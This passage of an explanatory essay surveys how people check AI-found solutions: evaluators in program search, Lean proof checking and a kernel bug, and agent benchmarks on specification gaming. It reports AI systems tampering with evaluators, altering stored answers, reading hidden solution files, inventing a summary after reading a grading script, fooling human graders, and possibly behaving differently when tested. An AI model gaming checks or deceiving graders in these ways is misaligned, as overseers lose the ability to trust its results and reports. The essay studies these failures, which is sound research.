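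The argument is reasonable, but the right step size will change as systems improve. A more capable system can do more in an hour, including more harm, so the steps may have to get shorter. Shorter steps require more reviews and leave less room for plans that make sense only as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could severely restrict systems far beyond human ability, and that nobody knows how severely.

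### Whether explanations can recover lost discoveries

MONA allows a system to explain its action before the overseer decides, so the overseer might approve an unfamiliar step they would otherwise have rejected. But training then also rewards explanations that are persuasive and false, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes one-step exploits more likely.

Explanations should help most when they contain something the overseer can check independently. For an unusual Go opening, the system could list the opponent's best replies and its own answers, and a strong player could play through the lines. Citing the system's own high estimate of its chances would add little. Some strategies may have no short explanation because their only support is the average result of millions of simulated games, and MONA would still exclude those.

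The outcome also depends on the overseer's expertise, because an overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge can approve a hazard or reject a discovery. The DeepMind researchers who trained the fusion controller would probably have accepted its unusual use of the coils, but the physicists in Lausanne knew about the mechanical strain.

Overseers can also learn. Go professionals now study moves they would have dismissed before 2016, so they would probably approve many more of them today. But programs found those moves through free search, and a program trained with MONA might never have found them. For riskier tasks, a separate system could search freely in a simulator while people studied its best results. The overseer could then approve a new strategy once they understood why it worked. Approving it only because it scored well in the simulator would bring back the exploits that MONA is meant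 to prevent.

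## Program search and mathematical proof: free search behind a strict checker

MONA loses strategies that its overseers can't foresee. In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid this loss by letting the system search freely and keeping only the results that pass a *checker*, a program that tests a finished result regardless of how it was found. This works well when checking a solution is much easier than finding one, but badly when the search can exploit flaws in the checker or when the checker tests something other than what people wanted.

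### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The evaluator is meant to filter out the plausible but false statements that language models often make.

Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which uses a grid in *n* dimensions where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no such line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions the answer is four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to try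 every possible set.

Checking a proposed set is easy, though. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can go through every pair and look for the third point in the set. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Testing it means checking about 131,000 pairs, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

In FunSearch, the language model writes a *priority function*, a short program that gives every point in the grid a number, instead of proposing a set directly. A fixed program then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one that doesn't complete a line to the set. The evaluator scores the resulting set by its size, and the model receives some of the better programs to modify. Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models of the time were very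 simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. Nobody on the team knew beforehand whether large cap sets had short descriptions.

Because the output was code, people could read it. In a related problem, whose solutions mathematicians use to build cap sets in very high dimensions, the researchers noticed that one high-scoring program treated coordinates alike if their positions had the same remainder after division by 4. With 12 coordinates numbered from 0, for example, positions 0, 4 and 8 form one group, and rotating the values within that group leaves a point's priority unchanged. The researchers confirmed that the resulting set had the same symmetry. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and quickly found far larger sets. This led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of cap sets.

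The restriction may have excluded an even larger set that lacks the symmetry. But the researchers imposed it after a free search had shown them where good solutions were, so they had some evidence that the narrower space was worth searching.

Some of the programs FunSearch produced also exploited flaws in their evaluators. Novikov describes programs that changed data the evaluator relied on, returned kinds of values it wasn't written to handle, or triggered unusual cases in the scoring. One altered the stored correct answer to make it easier to match. Novikov suspects this is especially likely when a language model is asked for code, because the evaluator has to run the code, which can then interfere with the evaluation.

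None of this casts doubt on the cap sets, because a cap set is a list of points that anyone can recheck with a new program independent of FunSearch.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which a language model modifies the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new ones.

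AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, about 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Anyone can confirm the matrix method exactly by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication, but only measurements support the scheduling rule, and these could change if Google's workload did. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately, including a version of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places.

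Open-source systems now do much the same. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and beating OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, also open source, on 6 of 9 problems with equal budgets. Newer systems include EvoX (March 2026).

Users have to tell such a system what counts as valid, which can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it toward valid solutions. The designers of the fusion controller also had difficulty specifying a constraint, even though every engineer in Lausanne already knew it. The mathematicians, however, could discover a missing constraint without straining a physical machine.

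### The CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes low-level programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. The company reported that these programs often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outsiders who tried the published code soon found that some of the speedups weren't real, and one user measured a threefold slowdown. A flaw in how the evaluation handled memory had let some programs pass the correctness test without doing the full computation. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem, strengthened the evaluation and revised its claims.

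The outside reviewers had a harder job than someone checking a cap set, whose validity doesn't depend on where the check runs. A fast program has to give the right output for every input, but a test covers only some inputs, and the program's measured speed depends on the chip and on how the tester times it. The reviewers therefore had to examine the evaluation as well as the programs, which they could do because Sakana AI had published its code. An enormous speedup over software that experts had already tuned was also a reason to look closely, though it didn't prove the result was wrong, since a real discovery might look the same.

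### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so a checker has to examine the argument instead of testing every case, as it would test every pair in a cap set. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

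In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For instance, a proof of "*A* implies *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. If *h* is such a function and *a* is a proof of *A*, then *h*(*a*) is a proof of *B*. To check this step, Lean only has to confirm that *a* has the type *h* requires. If *a* proves some other statement, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step. A long proof contains a great many steps about this simple.

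A small program called the *kernel* checks each proof. Everything outside the kernel may be wrong or malicious, including the AI that wrote the proof. The kernel does not check whether a strategy is sensible or a technique is familiar, so an argument that no mathematician would have tried can pass as easily as one from a textbook.

The kernel does reject another kind of good work, proofs that leave out steps readers can fill in. Almost every proof in a journal does this, and Lean can't accept one until somebody supplies the missing steps. Hales reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has made this much faster. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

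### The Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and came with no readable paper.

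In the announcement, Alpöge recalls steering the work to the right setting, after which Claude went far ahead. Part of the argument applies a construction called a theta lift repeatedly, each time to the previous result. For a sum over the whole numbers up to *X* that picks out primes and their powers, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". An overseer in MONA would have had to judge beforehand whether such a step was promising, whereas Lean's kernel only had to check it once the proof was complete.

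The Jacobian conjecture needed much less machinery. It concerns polynomial maps that take *n* complex numbers to *n* others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1, and (*u*, *v*) → (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it.

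By July 2026, a counterexample found with Fable, one of Anthropic's models, had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check the counterexample without trusting Lean or the AI, by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Tao noted that this check is extremely quick and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the counterexample.

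### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this Lean version is false.

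A formal statement that is accidentally false is fairly safe, because nobody can prove it and the failure would eventually draw attention. A statement that is accidentally easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because a proof search will succeed and may never address the hard problem. This is specification gaming with the theorem as the specification, and it can happen even when the proof is correct.

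The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put that statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

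Other theorems are harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions behind the statement alone, in an AI-generated library, and has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most exotic groups. He considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement by far the strongest evidence that it is right. This is reasonable, because most careless mistakes in such a list would make the classification false and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

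Sometimes the formal theorem openly differs from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the main result was checked in Lean, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" on the paper could easily have assumed that it was.

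Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, raise a related objection to OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". They show that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. Lean has therefore not checked the written argument, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse parts of it. The mismatch does not undermine the theorem, because a formal proof of the right statement is enough to establish it. They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate mathematical prose in every case. That result covers the worst possible texts and probably has little bearing on a careful statement of one theorem.

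### Whether the checker is sound

The kernel is software and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated programming mistakes, one in each checker. Lean's developers had a fix for the Lean bug one hour after someone reported it.

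In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is skeptical of second checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that had passed the main kernel, and compares relying on them to towing a spare car that then breaks down too. De Moura's account gives some evidence in their favor. An OpenAI model that specializes in computer security later found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can help, but not how often it will.

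A rare bug in a proof checker matters more when an AI writes the proofs, because a system that keeps trying may eventually hit it, much as repeated proposals can get past an aircraft's safety gate. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless asked to. That is reassuring about current models, but nobody has built this behavior into them.

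Breitner's own answer was con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) lists what that guarantee still assumes. Standard set theory must be consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program must work. The official kernel also checked con-leche's proof, so the guarantee is partly circular. To reduce the dependence on one compiler, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, then proved in Lean that the Rust version follows the original.

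Volunteers used all of these on the Riemann proof within about a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files, running each through Lean's kernel, and using nanoda to check the roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. Rubinstein also listed the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, because an author could "prove" anything by adding a convenient one. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

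The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checkers on an export of the proof, a plain data file that could not run any code. FunSearch's evaluators lacked this protection because they had to run programs, which could then tamper with the scoring. People who compile the original proof files still take a risk, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard isolated the code first for this reason. Outsiders can check a proof independently only if they have a computer that can run the checker. Buzzard's ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

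### Krenn's impossible result

In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn had no equivalent of Lean for his program, which assembled virtual optics experiments at random from the laboratory's equipment, such as lasers and beam splitters, and simulated the light that came out. When an arrangement produced useful *entanglement*, a quantum link between particles, the program added it to its toolbox as a building block for later experiments.

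Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about giving the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons linked in three possible ways. One can picture these as both red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn thought the entanglement could not have more than 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found an arrangement with 10.

This could have been a bug in the simulator, and Krenn needed a few days and a lot of discussion with doctoral advisor Anton Zeilinger to rule that out. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second did, and in quantum mechanics both possibilities remained open at once. Which crystal the photons came from was therefore another property that could be entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had demonstrated the underlying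 technique in 1991, but nobody had connected it to this kind of entanglement, and Krenn hadn't known about it.

If Krenn had programmed the limit of 9 as a sanity check, the program would have discarded the discovery as an error. Results that seem impossible usually do come from bugs, so such checks are useful, but it is better to have them flag a result for a person to examine than discard it.

The explanation proved more useful than the arrangement, because once the physicists understood it, they could extend the idea to many other cases by hand. They also counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers for a problem in graph theory, the study of points joined by links. The problem is to count the ways of splitting all the links among 2*n* points into complete pairings.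 For example, four points have six links, which split into three pairings in only one way. Physicists can now translate questions about such experiments into graph theory and the answers back into physics. Several groups have confirmed some of the predictions in the laboratory.

### Correct results that nobody understands yet

Krenn's result became credible when people understood it, whereas mathematicians knew the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct while hardly anybody understood it. Written versions of that proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Around the same time, a human author's 940-page draft proof appeared without a Lean version. It may have been easier to follow, but within hours readers using AI models were reporting problems in it.

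Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of several AI models. The November 22 version of the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements in classical language and proves none of them outright. The formal proof is complete, so the gap is only in the guide. Alpöge expected the formal proof to be massively simplified, and by November 25 a 76,000-line version existed, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed. It is less than half a percent of the original length but still far too long to read as a paper.

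Journals and conferences could separately ask for evidence that an author understands the work, for example by requiring a video in which the author explains it. The video should expose someone who can't explain the main idea at all, though it can't establish that a theorem is true, and an author could rehearse it without learning much.

Whether people need to understand a result depends on what they want to do with it. Someone who only needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof could rely on a Lean certificate for it. But the FunSearch team got their biggest improvement by reading the code, and Krenn's group got a new method from understanding their result.

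### Tasks without a checker

Checkers this strong need a goal that people can write down completely and a result that alone shows whether the goal was met. A proof does this because nothing that happens later can make it invalid. The learned fusion controller's result did not, because holding the plasma steady for two seconds gave little evidence about slow damage to the machine. The cooling controller's success depended on a temperature sensor that might have been faulty. A better checking program would not have helped in either case, because the missing information was in the physical world.

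Most work in medicine, teaching, management and public policy has no strict checker. People disagree about the goal, the effects take months or years to appear, and solutions have to be tested on real people. Free search is also riskier there, because the tests themselves can do harm.

Ordinary software falls in between. Breitner could prove con-leche correct because mathematicians can state exactly what a proof checker should do. Nobody can state as exactly what a good scheduling app should do, so its developers rely on tests and user complaints. They can still prove some of its properties, such as that one customer never sees another's data. Requiring such a proof would let an AI rewrite the code freely without breaking that rule, but the app could still be useless.

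## Language-model agents: telling a clever solution from an exploit

A proof checker can ignore how a proof was found because the theorem states exactly what people wanted. Language-model agents use software tools to do office work, usually following ordinary-language instructions that leave gaps. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, had found such a gap in an airline's rules.

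The test was τ2-bench, from the company Sierra, in which an agent serves simulated customers while following a company's policy. One distressed customer wanted to postpone a flight by two days but held a basic economy ticket, and the policy forbids changing flights on those tickets. But the policy also lets every passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. The model therefore proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flight. The test scored this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

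### Good service or evasion

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the route "insightful (and legitimate)". There is a good case for this view, since the written policy allowed both steps and the customer would pay the difference in fare. Airlines presumably sell basic economy cheaply because of its restrictions, so a passenger who pays for a better ticket is also paying for its flexibility. A helpful human agent might well suggest the same route.

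The model's system card, a longer technical document, is less favorable and describes the route as a "policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also reports a second loophole: the model canceled a booking and made a new one for the desired dates, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". Anthropic thinks empathy for the customers drove this behavior. When one simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking".

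The route sometimes included a third step, moving the passenger back to the cheaper cabin after the change. The passenger then has a basic economy ticket on new dates, which the rule forbids. If the airline also refunds the difference in fare, the passenger has gained that flexibility without paying for it. Adding this step looks like evasion, whereas the upgrade alone looks more like good service, though only the airline could confirm either. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, asks to whom such behavior is "aligned", and here the customer's interests and the airline's may well differ.

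The boat in CoastRunners circled because circling raised its score. The model's workaround in the airline test lowered its score, so the model was not gaming the test. If it was gaming anything, it was gaming the airline's written policy on the customer's behalf.

Scoring such routes as failures can mislead developers. Anthropic corrected the airline test to deal with the loopholes and several other errors in the tasks and grading. Claude Opus 4.5 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had both scored about 70 percent on the original. On the corrected version, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 percent. A developer who relied on the original test would have seen the two models as about equal, although the loopholes explain only part of the change in scores.

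Anthropic also found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated more clearly that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification. This wording resembles removing the auxiliary coils from the fusion controller, because it forbids changing flights after a paid upgrade along with the trick of upgrading and then downgrading again. A narrower rule could let passengers change flights after an upgrade as long as they stay in the higher cabin.

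### Tests in which an exploit is unmistakable

To measure how often models exploit their tasks, researchers need cases that are easier to classify than the airline one. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where gaming is fairly easy to identify.

Some of the tasks are impossible to complete honestly. In two settings, a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but one test requires a wrong answer, so any program that passes them all must have been fitted to the mistake. In another, the model has to summarize an article, but the file is empty, and the grading script checks little more than the format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the grading script and invented a summary.

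Other settings detect gaming by comparison. In one, a customer service agent has to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. Leaving out the link once doesn't prove gaming, so the researchers compare how often a model leaves it out with friendly and with hostile customers. If the model omits the link 10 percent of the time with friendly customers and 30 percent with hostile ones, the gaming rate is the difference, 20 percent. A reviewer who read the conversations one at a time could easily miss this pattern.

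Every leading model they tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. Most of these models date from 2025.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds exploits to 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship. In each game, the model can access a simulated file system that contains a shortcut. Software records when the model uses it, so nobody has to interpret the model's behavior. Twelve models each completed five runs of every game, playing it three times per run. The table gives the share of runs in which a model used the shortcut at least once.

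| Planted exploit | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Reading a hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Inserting text into what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The rates, averaged over the four exploits, ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a mean of 17.2 percent. Newer models have since replaced several of the models tested.

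A model's record on one exploit was a poor guide to the others. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but used bugs in 28 percent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least often but was the only model that often tampered with what its opponent read. A developer who tested for only one exploit could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

These measurements are reliable because the designers decided in advance what counts as an exploit, but this also limits them. The software flags a model for opening the solution file even if it was only looking through the directory and didn't use the answer. It also can't detect an exploit that nobody planted. Whether using a bug is cheating depends on the purpose of the task, as with the flipped Lego block.

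### What raises and lowers the rates

Reinforcement learning seems to make models game tasks considerably more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding tasks. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to exploit them.

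Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting.

Most models also used the shortcuts more often when Roth and colleagues made the tasks harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. People most want an unexpected solution when ordinary methods fail, but that is also when an unexpected solution is more likely to be an exploit.

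Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect on how often it used shortcuts, though the Claude and Gemini models used them less often under this threat. Experience had a larger effect. In runs of ten Wordle games with a continuous memory, a model that had read the solution file once almost always read it again. Roth and colleagues call this behavior addictive, but by then the model also had the file's location in its memory.

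Roth and colleagues found that each step from neutral instructions to an outright ban on exploits lowered exploit rates, but not to zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried warning the model against the specific exploit. The warning nearly ended false sales reports in a setting where the model could not otherwise meet its quota, but had much less effect on the programming tasks. They expect such warnings to work less well in practice, because developers won't know every exploit in advance.

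They also told the models to skip any task that couldn't be done, and the rate of invented summaries fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. This worked less well for programming. The approach is still attractive because letting a model report failure doesn't rule out any solution, good or bad.

The rates in ordinary use may differ from all of these figures, because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a few cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test, and a model could also suspect this without writing it.

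### How well people and AI judges separate the two

In ordinary use nobody has planted the exploit, so a person or another AI has to decide whether a surprising solution is sound, and either can be fooled. In a 2017 experiment, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched short video clips and chose the better attempt, and training reinforced whatever they preferred. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

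The evaluators knew what grasping is, but they could not judge depth well from a single camera. The researchers added visual cues to the scene to help with this. A second camera or a sensor on the fingers would have distinguished real grasps from fake ones more directly.

This case also shows why a reviewer's past accuracy can mislead. The evaluators might have judged nearly all ordinary attempts correctly, but training selected for attempts they would approve, even by mistake. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite later experiments in which language models similarly learned to deceive human graders.

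AI judges can read far more than people can, but they make mistakes too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent whose tests contradict each other, so that no honest program can pass them all. A language model, GLM-5, labelled the sentences in the agent's reasoning that showed it hacking. Compared with human labels, the judge had an F1 score of 0.784.

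The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2*T*/(2*T* + *F* + *M*),

where *T* is the number of hacking sentences the judge found, *F* the number of innocent sentences it flagged, and *M* the number of hacking sentences it missed. A score of 0.784 means about 55 errors for every 100 hacking sentences found. It does not tell us how these errors divide. A judge that finds 90 percent of the hacking sentences, with 31 percent of its flags wrong, has this score. So does one that finds only 69 percent, with 10 percent of its flags wrong. The first would suit a task where a missed exploit is dangerous, and the second a task where good surprises are valuable.

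The score also leaves out the innocent sentences that the judge correctly ignored, so nobody can calculate from it how often the judge would reject good work. A judge of single sentences might also do better or worse on complete solutions.

The judge flagged some sentences that only discussed a hack and others from cases where the agent went on to reject it, so Meek and colleagues had to filter the labels again when they needed examples of the agent choosing to hack. A developer who penalized every flagged sentence would also penalize an agent for considering a hack and deciding against it.

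Clear criteria can help a judge assess code that looks suspicious. A program may store earlier answers to save time or to cheat. Meek and colleagues therefore told a judge of the agent's code to accept stored answers that leave the program's output unchanged, but to count it as a hack if the program uses them to give a different answer to the same question later. Another judge was told to accept code that merely helps a broken test file find the program. Both criteria depend on what the code does, which someone can check by running it, so the judge doesn't have to guess the agent's motives.

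### A thousand surprises and one reviewer

Even an accurate reviewer can reject more good solutions than exploits if exploits are rare. If 50 of 1,000 unanticipated solutions are exploits, a reviewer that catches 90 percent of exploits but wrongly rejects 10 percent of good solutions would reject 45 exploits and 95 good solutions.

| | Exploits | Good solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 45 | 95 | 140 |
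| Admitted | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 68 percent of the solutions this reviewer rejects are good. Someone who checked only the admitted solutions would miss this and rate the reviewer highly, because fewer than 1 percent of those are exploits.

The result depends heavily on how common exploits are. If 500 of the 1,000 were exploits, the same reviewer would reject 450 exploits and only 50 good solutions, but would also admit 50 exploits, 10 percent of everything admitted. Roth and colleagues measured the share of runs in which a model used a planted shortcut, which doesn't show which case is more realistic. That depends on the share of surprising solutions that are exploits, which probably varies a great deal between tasks and is 100 percent for programs that pass contradictory tests.

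A second reviewer can recover many of the good solutions that the first rejected. Suppose the second reviewer is equally accurate, makes independent mistakes, and can overrule the first on any of the 140 rejected solutions. On average, this reviewer rescues 85.5 of the 95 good ones and lets through 4.5 of the 45 exploits. Together, the two reviewers lose about 10 good solutions instead of 95 and admit about 10 exploits instead of 5. This trade is worthwhile if an exploit does modest harm, but not if one can be catastrophic. It also depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes, so another person watching the robot hand through the same camera would have added little.

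Choosing the highest-scoring solutions can greatly increase the share of exploits among those admitted. Suppose developers keep only solutions above a high score that 2 percent of the good solutions and 40 percent of the exploits exceed. That leaves 19 good solutions and 20 exploits, so the share of exploits has risen from 5 percent to 51 percent before review. If the reviewer is as accurate on these as on the rest, about 17 good solutions and 2 exploits pass. More than 10 percent of the admitted solutions are then exploits, compared with 0.6 percent without the score cutoff.

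This happens only if exploits tend to score higher than good solutions. They often do, because an exploit can raise the score without doing the hard part of the task, as with the programs that tampered with their evaluators in program search. The airline route, by contrast, scored as a failure, so a developer who kept only the highest scorers would have discarded it before any reviewer saw it.

Training on the reviewer's decisions is riskier still. The five admitted exploits are the ones this reviewer can't recognize, and training would make solutions like them more common. If the next batch contained 50 exploits of this kind, the reviewer might catch none. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to audit the results.

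### Written rules for doubtful cases

Developers also give models written rules for cases where the model can't tell whether a solution is legitimate. Meek and colleagues tested a strict set of nine principles. One reads "When uncertain, assume it's gaming" and requires the model to take the faithful path instead. Another requires it to report impossible tests rather than search for a trick that passes them.

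With these principles in its instructions, Qwen3.5-27B hacked the contradictory tests 2 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent without them. The "assume it's gaming" rule may not account for much of this improvement, because the instructions also banned specific tricks and required the model to analyze its approach before writing code and after every failed test. The experiment used a single model and one main set of tasks, and Meek and colleagues expect written instructions to become less effective in very long tasks.

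They therefore tried changing the model's internal activity directly. They found a direction *v* in that activity which distinguished reasoning that led to a hack from reasoning that declined one. If *p* is how far the activity lies along *v*, and τ is a chosen limit, their "capping" method subtracts

max(0, *p* − τ) · *v*.

The method changes nothing while *p* is below the limit. It reduced hacking to 3 percent or less without significantly changing how many ordinary problems the model solved. It works like a safety gate inside the model and has the same weakness, because an unusual but honest idea might also exceed the limit. Tests on ordinary programming problems would hardly reveal this weakness, since those problems have familiar solutions.

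Following the strict rule sacrifices little value when a faithful alternative is available and nearly as good, as it usually is in routine programming. It sacrifices more when the unusual solution is the valuable one. Suppose the rule makes the reviewer in the earlier example catch 98 percent of exploits but reject 40 percent of good solutions. The reviewer then admits 1 exploit instead of 5, and rejects 380 good solutions instead of 95. That is about 71 more good solutions rejected for each additional exploit caught, so the stricter rule is worthwhile only if an exploit does more than about 71 times as much harm as a good solution does good.

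The companies' general guidance relies more on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and be truthful about what they do and what they are unsure of.

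Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They want Claude to find the best action in such cases, and they reject "refuse-if-in-doubt" helpfulness. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behavior more widely. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this is not in the person's interest, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

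Askell and Carlsmith do favor firm rules when mistakes are very costly, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. A model that hacks 27 percent of the impossible tests arguably meets the condition about unreliable judgment, so a strict rule for programming tests could fit their general approach.

OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Together these suggest that an agent should ask when a wrong guess would have real consequences, and otherwise proceed.

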